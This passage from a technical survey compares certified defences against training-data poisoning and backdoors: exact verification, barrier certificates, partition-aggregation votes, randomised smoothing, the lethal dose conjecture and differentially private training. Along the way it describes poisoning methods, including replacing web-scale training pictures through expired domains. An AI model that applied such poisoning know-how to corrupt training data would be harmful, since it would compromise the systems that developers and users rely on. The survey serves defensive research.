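Removing all the looseness means never boxing the weights. In their 2026 work on exact certification, Sosnin and colleagues encode the data changes, every training step and the final test in a single mixed-integer quadratic program. For each training example $i$, a variable $s_i$ equals 1 if the adversary changes it and 0 otherwise, and the budget is the constraint

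$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \le n$$

Other constraints define the poisoned inputs and labels, and the gradient and weights at every training step. The objective is the number of test errors, or whatever else the adversary wants to maximise.

A solver for such a problem searches for the strongest attack. Each solution it finds is a poisoned dataset together with the training run that follows from it, so it is a working attack. At the same time, the solver relaxes the problem to compute an upper limit on what any attack could achieve, which is a certificate. It splits the problem into cases and discards those whose upper limit is below the best attack found so far. When the best attack reaches the overall upper limit, the solver has proved that no stronger attack exists. If time runs out first, the attack and the certificate are both still valid, but a gap remains between the attack's strength and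 the upper limit.

Every model in these experiments is a single linear layer. The iris classifier used four measurements per flower and trained on 80 examples for 16 steps, and the adversary could replace eight examples. The half-moons task used nine features computed from each point's two coordinates. Each problem ran on eight processor threads with a one-hour limit.

The interval methods certified nothing in these settings, partly because their budget applies to each batch separately. With batches of 20 Iris examples, a budget of eight per batch lets the adversary poison 40% of the data, and a different 40% on each pass. The exact program uses the same $s_i$ throughout training, so the adversary can poison only eight examples in total, or 10% of the data.

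The exact method still depends on interval bounds, which supply the constants the program needs to encode yes-or-no choices. Each constant must be certain to exceed the quantity involved. Loose constants give weak upper limits, so Sosnin and colleagues tighten them before the main search. They solve two extra problems for one artificial point that can replace any test point, instead of two for every test point. They also keep the variables for inserted examples separate from those for clean ones, so that the wide bounds on the inserted examples do not spread to the clean ones. Both measures sped up the proof but hardly affected the search for attacks. To find attacks faster, Sosnin and colleagues added a search that swaps a few poisoned labels at a time and retrains.

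The method can handle larger budgets on some problems than on others. With flipped labels on the half-moons, it got no further than five flips. Brute force would also have worked for up to four, since there are only about 4.1 million ways to flip at most four of 100 labels. On the diabetes data, the method found the optimal attack with 50 shifted labels. Squared loss on a linear model needs yes-or-no variables only to select the poisoned examples. Brute force is not an option on this data because the labels can vary continuously.

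Exact verification has not yet been extended to the models for which instability is most serious. A linear model has a convex loss, so no barriers separate its minima. The diabetes attack made the training loss oscillate, but it did not rely on unstable training, because changing a label does not change the curvature of a squared loss. The oscillation must come from errors that the poisoned labels add at every step.

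Neural networks are much harder to encode. The number of yes-or-no variables grows with the product of the number of hidden units, the batch size and the number of training steps. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need about 20 million of them. For now, exact verification is mainly useful for finding the true worst case on small problems, so that a developer can compare it with the result of an attack or a certificate that takes less computation.

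### Barrier certificates

A different approach avoids following the run at all. Engineers prove that a machine can never enter a dangerous state by finding a boundary that it cannot cross. Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, apply this idea to training. They call weights unsafe if the model's test accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the weights that satisfies three conditions for every permitted dataset:

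$$\begin{aligned} B(\theta) &\le 0 && \text{for all starting weights} \\ B(\theta) &> 0 && \text{for all unsafe weights} \\ B(\theta_{\text{next}}) &\le 0 && \text{whenever } B(\theta) \le 0 \end{aligned}$$

where $\theta_{\text{next}}$ stands for the weights after one more training step. Training begins where $B$ is at most 0 and can never leave that region, so it never becomes unsafe.

The two-valley example has a simple barrier if training starts at $w = 0.01$. Suppose that negative weights are unsafe because they turn the plane into a frog, and let

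$$B(w) = (w - 0.005)(w - 2)$$

This function is at most 0 exactly when $w$ lies between 0.005 and 2. This range contains the starting weight and no unsafe weights. For any $a$ between −0.000001 and 0.000001, the update $1.1w - 0.1w^3 + 0.1a$ maps the range to values between about 0.0055 and 1.41, which are still inside it. So no permitted poison can move the weight to the other valley, however long training lasts. If training starts at $w = 0$, no barrier exists, because the poisoned run does become unsafe.

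Such a proof would be as strong as the other methods' proofs and would not get looser with every step. But nobody knows how to find an exact barrier for a network with millions of weights. Taheri and colleagues instead train a second neural network to act as $B$. They train between 1,500 and 5,000 models on poisoned data, label the final weights as safe or unsafe, and adjust $B$ until it satisfies the conditions on these samples. Then they check it on fresh ones.

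If $B$ satisfies the conditions on all $N$ fresh samples, a statistical bound applies. Suppose that a share $p$ of all possible samples violates them. The chance that $N$ independent samples contain no violation is $(1-p)^N$, so the researchers can rule out a share of $p$ or more with confidence $1 - \beta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With about 1,800 samples and a confidence of 99.99%, $p$ is 0.005. On handwritten digits, where the adversary could change every image, the reported accuracy is at least 90% for changes of up to 0.13 per pixel. The CIFAR-10 experiment, on a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, used only 600 samples, which raises $p$ to 0.015. The reported running times for poisoning range from 13 to 138 minutes.

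### What the probability covers

This work's abstract refers to worst-case poisoning, but its proof covers all but a share $p$ of poisoning scenarios drawn from the sampling distribution. If one permitted dataset in a million ruins the model, 1,800 random samples will almost certainly miss it, but an adversary can search for it instead of sampling at random.

Attacks that alter every training image show how wide this gap can be. Random noise of up to 8/255 on every CIFAR-10 image did little harm, so someone who trained 1,800 networks on such noise could state with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of noisy datasets do serious damage. Yet the changes Fowl and colleagues chose within the same limit pushed accuracy below chance. Taheri and colleagues sample from known attacks instead of random noise, which is a harder test. Their guarantee covers those attacks at the sampled strengths, but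 an adversary can use a different attack.

Another gap in the barrier argument is that it needs the third condition to hold at every step of a run, but the published algorithm samples only starting and final weights. A single violation breaks the argument, and even with samples from the whole run, a violation rate of 0.5% per step would allow about five violations in 1,000 steps.

A simpler test gives much the same assurance. If a developer trains 1,800 models on randomly drawn poisoned datasets and all of them remain accurate, the same formula shows, with 99.99% confidence, that at most about 0.5% of such runs fail. It is unclear what the barrier adds. Taheri and colleagues also note that their certified limits are close to the largest changes their sampled models survived. This shows that the barrier agrees with the samples, but a worst-case adversary could need much smaller changes than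 either indicates.

The probabilistic guarantee is still useful when errors in the data are accidental and the samples resemble them closely, as with noisy measuring instruments. It also averages over random starting weights, so unlike the other methods, it does not depend on one seed.

### Five methods compared

| Method | Guarantee | Permitted changes | Scale tested | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
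| Abstract Gradient Training | Holds for every permitted dataset, but often vacuous | Up to $n$ examples per batch, changed slightly or replaced | Dense layers of a convolutional network during fine-tuning | Fixed seed; large batches and few steps; clipping if examples can be replaced |
| FullCert | Holds for every permitted dataset, but often vacuous | Tiny changes to all training inputs and the test input | Images of two digits | Fixed seed; rounding errors do not matter |
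| MIBP-Cert | Holds for every permitted dataset, and tighter for large changes | Slight changes to all examples, including structured changes to survey answers | About 100 weights, usually 5 to 10 passes | Fixed seed; a loss that the solver can encode or bound |
| Exact verification | The true worst case, or a sound bound if time runs out | Up to $n$ examples in total, changed slightly or replaced | One linear layer, up to 320 training examples | Fixed seed; poisoned examples keep the place of the originals |
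| Neural barrier certificates | Holds for all but a small share of sampled scenarios, with high confidence | Changes to inputs, not to labels | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights | Samples that represent the real threat; thousands of training runs |

The method that handles the largest networks is the only one whose guarantee does not cover a worst-case adversary. The others are most practical for fine-tuning a few layers of a trusted model in large batches, because the intervals have little time to widen.

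## Certificates from votes and from added noise

Interval methods often give vacuous guarantees because they must bound how far every training step could move the weights. A developer can avoid tracking training by assuming that the adversary controls any model trained on poisoned data, and then limiting how many models the poisoned data can affect.

### A vote among models that share no data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each part, and returns the class with the most votes. A hash function assigns each example to a part. For images, it adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by $k$. The assignment depends only on the example, so inserting or deleting one example changes only one part. Even if training is chaotic and the model for that part changes completely, at most one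 vote changes.

Suppose that 150 of 250 models vote "plane", 80 vote "frog" and 20 vote for other classes. The best an adversary can do with one insertion or deletion is to turn a vote for "plane" into a vote for "frog", which cuts the lead of 70 by two. After 35 such changes, both classes have 115 votes. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the answer is safe against 35 changes if "plane" has the lower number and against 34 if "frog" does. In general, if $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the certificate is

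$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Replacing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the new example may land in a different part. The 35 changes therefore cover only 17 replacements.

This formula does not include the learning rate, curvature or architecture. The proof only requires each model to be a fixed function of its own part of the data. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each part before training, so that the original order of the data has no effect, and fix each model's random seed. They use a different seed for each part, which makes the models' outputs less correlated and the vote more accurate.

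The main drawback is that each model trains on little data. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Parts | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
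| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

Using $k$ parts limits the largest possible certificate to $k/2$, so more parts raise that limit, but they also weaken every voter. Models can learn handwritten digits from much less data. With 1,200 parts, the vote was 95.85% accurate and the median certificate was 448.

If the adversary can only flip labels, the images can be trusted, so all the models can share features learned from the whole set of images without labels. Each part is then needed only for its labels. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.02% accurate on CIFAR-10, with a median certificate of 392 flipped labels.

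The count also applies to backdoors. The certificate guarantees that the ensemble gives a picture with a trigger the same answer it would have given after clean training. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this answer is wrong if the trigger also fools cleanly trained models.

### Reusing examples and holding a run-off

The count assumes that every poisoned example affects a model that was voting for the winner. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) make this harder for the adversary by using each example to train several models. They split the data into $kd$ pieces and train $kd$ models, each on $d$ of the pieces. Each model is still trained on about $1/k$ of the data, and each example influences $d$ models.

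For instance, with $k = 50$ and $d = 16$ there are 800 models, and one example influences 16 of them. If all 16 vote "plane", poisoning that example can cut the lead over "frog" by 32 votes. If instead nine vote "plane", three "frog" and four something else, poisoning it can cut the lead by at most $2 \cdot 9 + 4 = 22$. The certificate assumes that the adversary picks the most damaging pieces, but even the models trained on those pieces usually don't all vote the same way.

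*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses the votes that went to neither of the top two classes. After the first round, every model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher. If 15 of the 20 remaining models in the example score "plane" above "frog", the result is 165 to 85, and an adversary now needs 40 changes instead of 35 for "frog" to catch up. The adversary can also knock "plane" out in the first round by lifting two classes above it, or lift a third class past "frog" and have that class win the run-off. The certificate is the smallest number of changes that any of these attacks could need.

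The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method classifies correctly and certifies.

| Method | Models | 10 changes | 20 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, $k = 50$ | 50 | 46.44% | 19.36% | 0% |
| Plain vote with run-off | 50 | 49.09% | 21.30% | 0% |
| Finite aggregation, $d = 32$ | 1,600 | 50.31% | 19.93% | 0% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 52.55% | 21.97% | 0% |
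| Plain vote, $k = 250$ | 250 | 44.31% | 34.01% | 13.55% |
| Plain vote with run-off | 250 | 46.14% | 37.90% | 17.53% |
| Finite aggregation, $d = 16$ | 4,000 | 46.52% | 37.56% | 15.79% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 4,000 | 48.33% | 40.71% | 20.52% |

The zeros follow from the limit of $k/2$, which is 25 changes for $k = 50$. Finite aggregation barely changes clean accuracy (70.44%, compared with 70.15% for the plain vote at $k = 50$) but multiplies the training time by $d$. For $k = 250$, training took about 47 hours on one GPU with $d = 16$, compared with about three hours for the plain vote. The run-off is usually the better choice. It needs no extra training, although it slightly lowers clean accuracy because it also uses models that do poorly on the image in question.

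Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of up to 27 percentage points over finite aggregation, but this figure may not be reliable. It comes from a variant that trains several models with different seeds on every part and averages their scores. With $k = 50$, this variant certified 27.47% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changes when it used 16 models per part, and 47.61% when it used 32 models per part. Doubling the number of models made almost no difference in all the other settings they tested, and nothing in the method explains this jump.

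Otherwise, the choice of seed has little effect on the totals. Over 16 repetitions of the plain vote, the certified share had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

All these percentages assume that the adversary can use the whole budget against each test image separately, but a real adversary has to choose one poisoned dataset for all of them. Suppose a model classifies two test images correctly and the adversary can change either answer but not both. Neither image is certified, yet accuracy cannot fall below 50%. For the plain vote with 50 parts and a single change, Wang and colleagues found that 67.85% of CIFAR-10 images were individually certified, while the guaranteed accuracy on the whole test set was 68.79%. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes such collective guarantees for larger budgets by solving an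 integer program for the largest number of predictions that one poisoned dataset can change.

### Random samples and random labels

The parts don't have to be disjoint if the developer can bound how often poison appears in them. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) derives a certificate from bagging, an old technique in which every model trains on its own random sample of the data. Suppose an adversary replaces 100 of 60,000 examples and each model trains on 30 random draws. The chance that a sample contains no poison is $(1 - 100/60{,}000)^{30}$, or about 95.1%. Poisoning can therefore lower the winning class's share of the vote by at most 4.9 percentage points and raise another class's share by as much, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 9.8 points.

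On handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of test images against 100 modified, deleted or inserted examples. Their bound is the best possible without assumptions about how the models learn. Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, bagging certified less than 40% of images against ten changes, while the plain vote certified 46%. However, bagging's threat model is somewhat more general, since a modified example counts as one change under bagging and as two under the plain vote. Bagging certificates can fail with a small probability, because the developer must estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models.

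Bagging is an example of randomised smoothing over training sets. The developer chooses a way to randomly disturb the training data, trains many models on disturbed copies, and returns their majority prediction. If the disturbance is large compared with the adversary's changes, the disturbed clean data and the disturbed poisoned data have similar distributions, so the vote shares must also be similar, whatever happens during training.

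Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, applied this idea to labels. With two classes, they flip every training label with probability $q$. If the winning class then gets a share $p$ of the vote, no adversary can change the prediction by flipping up to $r$ labels, where

$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)}$$

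If 99% of the models agree, the formula certifies 19 flips with $q = 0.4$ but none with $q = 0.1$. More noise allows more flips to be certified at a given level of agreement, but models trained on data with 40% wrong labels will rarely reach 99% agreement. With $q = 0.1$, certifying 19 flips requires the losing class's share of the vote to be below about $10^{-29}$, and nobody could train enough models to establish that.

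Rosenfeld and colleagues solved this problem without training the noisy copies. They use a linear classifier on fixed features, fitted by least squares, so its output for a test image is a weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$ of the training labels, with weights $\alpha_i$ that do not depend on the labels. With random labels, the output behaves like a weighted sum of coin tosses, and a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that it falls on the wrong side of 1/2. The resulting certificate requires no sampling and has no chance of failure.

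The method certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 flipped labels, less than half the median number for the semi-supervised vote. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, an attack could change an undefended model's answer on more than 99% of test images with 23 flips or fewer. The smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3% of the test images against up to 23 flips. These guarantees assume that no poisoned label influenced the features.

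### Noise on the images

To cover changes to the images themselves, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add Gaussian noise to every training image. The certificate limits the total ℓ2 distance between the clean and the poisoned dataset, which is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. With two classes, a vote share $p$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction is safe within the radius

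$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote of 97.7%, the radius is 1.

Such radii are small for a whole dataset. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate Weber and colleagues had reported by 2020 for a training set of 13,007 images of ones and sevens was a distance of 2. That is enough to turn four black pixels white across the whole set. In tests without a guarantee, RAB correctly classified about 40% of the backdoored MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that fooled ordinary models, so it could certify no more than that share of them.

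Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, combine bagging with noise that randomly replaces pixel values and labels. Their certificate covers attacks that change up to a set number of values in each example, by any amount. Zhang and colleagues report that BagFlip matched or beat earlier methods on attacks without a trigger and beat them on backdoors. Preparing a certificate takes on the order of $d^3 + k^2d^2$ operations for images with $d$ pixels and samples of $k$ images, or about 6.6 billion for 784 pixels and samples of 100. BagFlip also uses the same noise for pixels and labels, so it cannot certify against changed labels in a ten-class task whose pixels are only black or white.

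Rose and Oprea's 2026 framework includes all of these noises as special cases. It lets a developer combine random sampling with noise on the training images, the labels and the test image. Rose and Oprea bound several f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ, between the disturbed clean data and the disturbed poisoned data. They then check whether any vote within those bounds would produce a different winner.

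Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is the simplest f-divergence. Suppose that an adversary poisons $m$ of $n$ images and moves each by an ℓ2 distance of at most $\varepsilon$. For samples of $k$ images and Gaussian noise, the vote share of any class can shift by at most

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \Pr[s \text{ poisoned images in the sample}] \cdot \left(2\Phi\Big(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1\right)$$

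The table applies this formula to a dataset with 1% poison, samples of 100 images and $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Largest change per image, $\varepsilon$ | Largest shift in a vote share |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 points |
| 1 | 48 points |
| 2 | 62 points |
| Unlimited (bagging alone) | 63 points |

The noise helps a lot against small changes but hardly at all against large ones. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern using tighter divergences. On handwritten digits with $\sigma = 0.5$, they certified much larger shares of poison than plain bagging when each change was at most 1, but the advantage almost vanished at a limit of 2. The noise also lowers accuracy on clean data. Label noise was especially damaging and helped only in tasks with two classes. In distinguishing ones from sevens, combining it with strong image noise extended the certificates to 3.5% poison.

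RAB certified nothing useful against backdoors on the same two digits when more than 0.5% of the images were poisoned, whereas the new framework still certified more than 45% of test images at 2%. The improvement comes from sampling. If 2% of the 13,007 images (260) each move by a distance of 1, the whole dataset moves by about 16, but a sample of 100 contains only about two of them and moves by about 1.4. Still, 45% is a weak guarantee for a task with two classes, since always predicting "one" is right about half the time, however much of the data is poisoned.

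Rose and Oprea also compute exactly the same certificates as BagFlip with fewer operations. If the adversary changes at most ten pixels per image, the number of operations in the example above falls from billions to about a million, ignoring constant factors. Training still takes a lot of computation, since they used 10,000 models for handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### An adversary who touches every example

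Voting gives no guarantee if every part of the training data may contain poison. Under the proof's assumptions, an adversary who changes one example in each of 250 parts could control all 250 votes. This holds even if the changes are invisible, because the certificate depends on how many examples are altered, not on how much each one is altered. The lack of a guarantee does not mean the ensemble would fail, and it might well tolerate small measurement errors in every image. It would be less likely to withstand the shortcut attacks, since all the models could learn the same faint code for the label.

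Gaussian noise can cover changes to every example, but the examples have to share the allowance. If all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images move by the same distance, a total radius of 1 leaves each of them

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0045$$

With pixel values from 0 to 1, this is just enough to change one of an image's 3,072 values by one brightness level, or 1/255. Spread evenly over the whole image, it comes to about 0.00008 per value. FullCert's limit on ones and sevens was similar, at 0.0001 per pixel.

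The invisible changes used in many attacks are about 390 times larger. Changing every value in the dataset by 8/255 moves the dataset a distance of about 389. Certifying a change that large with a vote of 97.7% would require noise with a standard deviation of about 194, which would completely obscure the pictures.

Sampling allows a larger change to each image, because under Rose and Oprea's formula only the images in one model's sample have to share the radius. With samples of 500, each image gets $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045, ten times as much as before. But every model then has to learn from 500 noisy images, and the tolerated change is still about 39 times smaller than a change of 8/255 per value.

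### The lethal dose conjecture

Some of these limits may apply to any method. Suppose that even the best learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to classify a given input reliably. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that no defence can then guarantee the right answer for that input if an adversary may insert or delete more than $N/n$ of the $N$ training examples, up to a constant factor.

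The rare aircraft that appeared in 100 of 50,000 training images fit this limit. If their label can't be guessed from other aircraft, a learner needs about 500 images to have a good chance of seeing one, so $N/n$ is 50,000/500, or 100. Relabelling 50 of the 100 pictures, which counts as 50 deletions and 50 insertions, is enough to remove the information about their label.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for tasks like this one, where every input has its own unrelated label, and for tasks where each class has exactly one input. They also analysed classes with Gaussian distributions. More generally, they compared two possible data distributions that require different answers. If the total variation distance between them is $\delta$, telling them apart takes at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean examples, and an adversary can make them indistinguishable by changing $\delta N$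 examples on average.

The argument gives only a minimum for the number of clean examples a learner needs, and the actual number can be much higher when labels are noisy. Suppose that the correct label appears on 51% of a million otherwise identical pictures and the wrong one on 49%. A learner needs about 1,100 examples to be right three times out of four, so the conjecture puts the lethal dose at around 900. But the correct label leads by 20,000, so an adversary has to relabel about 10,000 pictures to overturn it. This gap widens as the labels get noisier, so a constant factor can't account for it, and the conjecture seems too pessimistic for such tasks.

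It may also exaggerate the threat to overall accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that attacking different test inputs may require different poison, which one dataset might not be able to contain.

Where the conjecture holds, partition aggregation is close to the best possible defence. A developer who gives each model just enough data to be reliable gets $N/n$ models, and the vote can tolerate a fixed fraction of that number. The most promising way to improve the certificate is then to find models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with stronger data augmentation, which let models on CIFAR-10 reach the same accuracy with half as many images. They doubled the number of parts, and the vote tolerated about twice as many changes at similar accuracy. On traffic signs, the number of tolerated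 changes more than tripled.

### A guarantee for a different learner

These certificates cover a vote among many models, or the average prediction over many random disturbances of the data, but not an ordinary single model trained on the whole dataset. A single model corresponds to a vote with one part, and its certificate is zero.

The modified learner can be much less accurate. The vote with 50 parts classifies about 70% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while a ResNet-18 trained on all the images classifies about 95% correctly, though the voting networks also use an older design. Every answer requires running all 50 models. Voting also requires answers that can be counted, so certificates for generated text require additional techniques.

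Certificates from votes hold for deep networks trained from scratch for 200 passes over the data, and interval methods cannot certify training nearly that long. The certificates are probably loose, because the proof assumes that one altered example gives the adversary full control of a model. The median certificate on CIFAR-10 is nine insertions or deletions, whereas the targeted attacks on ordinary networks typically altered 500 images and still failed on some targets.

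Guaranteeing a vote against web-scale poisoning can require a very large number of models. Someone who buys enough expired domains can replace about 40,000 of 400 million pictures. Each replacement counts as two changes, so even a unanimous vote would need 160,000 models, each trained on about 2,500 pictures. Assigning pictures to parts by web address instead of content would halve the number of models, because a replacement would then stay in the same part. A developer who wants to deploy one model can instead use differential privacy, which limits the influence of each example by adding noise during training.

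## Making training less sensitive to its data

Differential privacy is one of several ways to limit how much each example affects the trained model. The oldest guarantees of such a limit apply to convex losses, where training can always reach the lowest loss.

### Removing outliers before convex training

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bounded the damage poisoning can do to a linear classifier when the defender removes outliers before training. The adversary adds $q$ poisoned examples for every clean one. The defender keeps only examples inside a feasible set $F$, such as those close enough to their class average.

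Training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest total loss, so any other weights $\theta$ have a total at least as high. Since losses are never negative,

$$L_c(\hat\theta) \;\le\; L_c(\hat\theta) + q\,L_p(\hat\theta) \;\le\; L_c(\theta) + q \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

where $L_c$ is the average loss on the clean data, $L_p$ the average on the poison and $\ell$ the loss on one example. Suppose some reference classifier has a clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything the filter lets through. With 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, the trained model's clean loss cannot exceed 0.09. The training run doesn't appear in this argument, so there is no error to follow from step to step.

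Steinhardt and colleagues find a good reference classifier by alternating between finding the worst feasible example and adjusting the classifier to it. Together, these examples form an attack, which gives a lower bound to compare with the upper bound. The bound on test loss also assumes that the clean training loss is close to the test loss, and that the filter removes no clean examples that matter.

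With a filter that knew the true class averages, no tested attack pushed the error above 4% on images of ones and sevens or on the Dogfish images, even at 30% poison. The certified upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%, respectively. On IMDB reviews, which have 89,527 distinct words as features, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the same kind of filter, because the many irrelevant words let the attacker create harmful examples that passed it.

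A real defender has to estimate the class averages from poisoned data. At 30% poison, an attack shifted these averages enough to let harmful examples through, raising the error on ones and sevens from 1% to 40%. The dataset was still safe at 5% poison or less.

Steinhardt and colleagues note that their upper bounds are invalid for non-convex losses, because an attacker could steer training into a bad local minimum. The assumption about test loss is also less reliable for neural networks. A large network can fit clean and poisoned examples almost perfectly and still misclassify the attacker's target, so a low training loss is weak evidence of a low test loss.

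### Label flips in very wide networks

One way to recover convexity is to make the network extremely wide. Each weight then moves so little during training that the gradients of the output hardly change, and the output is almost a linear function of the weights. The neural tangent kernel describes how training on one example affects the output for another:

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_j)\big]$$

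where the average is over random starting weights. The kernel depends on the inputs but not on the labels, so an adversary who can only flip labels cannot change it.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) derives an exact certificate. With a suitable loss, an infinitely wide network is equivalent to a support vector machine, a classifier whose output for a test input $t$ is $\sum_i y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti}$. The labels $y_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$, and training chooses each example's weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a constant $c$. Choosing the weights is a convex problem, so a fixed list of conditions describes its solution. The researchers add these conditions to the attacker's problem of choosing which labels to flip, then rewrite the result exactly as a mixed-integer linear program. They can certify one prediction or a whole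 test set at once. In most of the architectures they tested, worst-case accuracy levelled off over an intermediate range of label flips.

The program becomes impractical beyond a few hundred labelled examples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, removed most of the computation by regularising strongly. Training minimises an objective that changes with $\alpha_i$ at the rate

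$$-1 + \sum_j y_i y_j \alpha_j Q_{ij} \;\le\; -1 + c \sum_j |Q_{ij}|$$

If $c$ is small enough that the right side is never positive, raising $\alpha_i$ never makes the objective worse. Every $\alpha_i$ therefore ends at $c$ regardless of the labels, and the prediction is the sign of $\sum_i y_i Q_{ti}$.

The prediction is decided by a weighted vote of the training labels, and the best attack is to flip the labels with the largest contributions first. Suppose five examples contribute 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of 7. Flipping the first label lowers the total to 1, and also flipping the second lowers it to −3, which changes the prediction. The prediction is therefore safe against any one flip but not against two.

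On CIFAR-10, a single model of this kind still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the data. Levine and Feizi's vote with 1,000 parts cannot certify more than 500 flips. However, the single model was a network with no nonlinear functions, and its inputs were features that another network had learned from the images without labels, so it was in effect a linear classifier on trusted features. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified votes among wide networks trained with a regression loss, and found a median of 219 certified flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. The 10-part result improves on the 1,000-part vote of the same wide networks, but not on the best earlier result, the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached with their own voters.

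With high probability, the output of a finite network of width $w$ differs from that of the support vector machine by order $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$. This is about 0.22 at width 1,000 and 0.014 at width one million, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the network. A developer would have to show that the prediction's margin exceeds this error before applying the certificate to a network of ordinary size.

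Graph data, where each example is a node linked to others, often have few labels. This suits the exact method but makes voting inaccurate. Splitting the labels of the Cora-ML graph into 281 parts leaves about four labels per part for seven classes. With 80 parts, a vote was about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for one network. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) fill in each part with labels and links guessed from that part's own data, so a poisoned label or link can still affect only one voter. Their certificates cover both kinds of poisoning and do not depend on the network's width.

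### A two-layer network with shifted labels

Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar (2020) proved a result for networks of finite size in *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack*. The true labels come from a two-layer network whose hidden units share one set of weights $w^*$. Each time the learner requests a label, an adversary shifts it with some probability, by up to $\nu$.

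The learner does not use gradient descent. In the simplest case, a single unit that outputs $\max(0, w \cdot x)$, it updates

$$w(t+1) = w(t) + \eta\,\big(y - f_{w(t)}(x)\big)\,x$$

which leaves out the derivative of the unit. The proof assumes that $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely. Since $\max(0,z) = (z + |z|)/2$, and the terms with $|z|$ cancel between $x$ and $-x$, the average update on clean labels is $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\Sigma\,(w^* - w)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs. The unit is nonlinear, but on average it trains like a linear model, and old error shrinks.

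With probability $1-p$, the learner can get within about $\nu/\sqrt{pK}$ of the true weights. $K$ is roughly $\sigma/(\beta\sqrt{n}) - 1$ for $n$ independent Gaussian inputs with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an adversary who shifts a share $\beta$ of the labels. With 100 inputs of standard deviation 1 and 5% of labels attacked, $K$ is about 1, so the learner gets within $3.2\nu$ with 90% probability. With 10% attacked, $K$ is almost zero and the guarantee is useless. Karmakar and colleagues show that the trade-off is nearly optimal when the adversary attacks every label, but the result does not cover changed inputs or networks with several independently trained layers.

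### Clipping and noise

Differentially private training works for deep networks and makes no assumption about the loss. Its purpose is to hide whether any one person's record was in the training data. A randomised training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

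The usual method, DP-SGD, makes two changes to stochastic gradient descent, which *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) describes as clipping and noise. It shortens every example's gradient $g_i$ to a length of at most $C$ and adds Gaussian noise $\xi_t$ with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to their sum:

$$\theta(t+1) = \theta(t) - \frac{\eta}{b}\Big(\sum_{i \in B_t} g_i \min\{1,\, C/\|g_i\|\} + \xi_t\Big)$$

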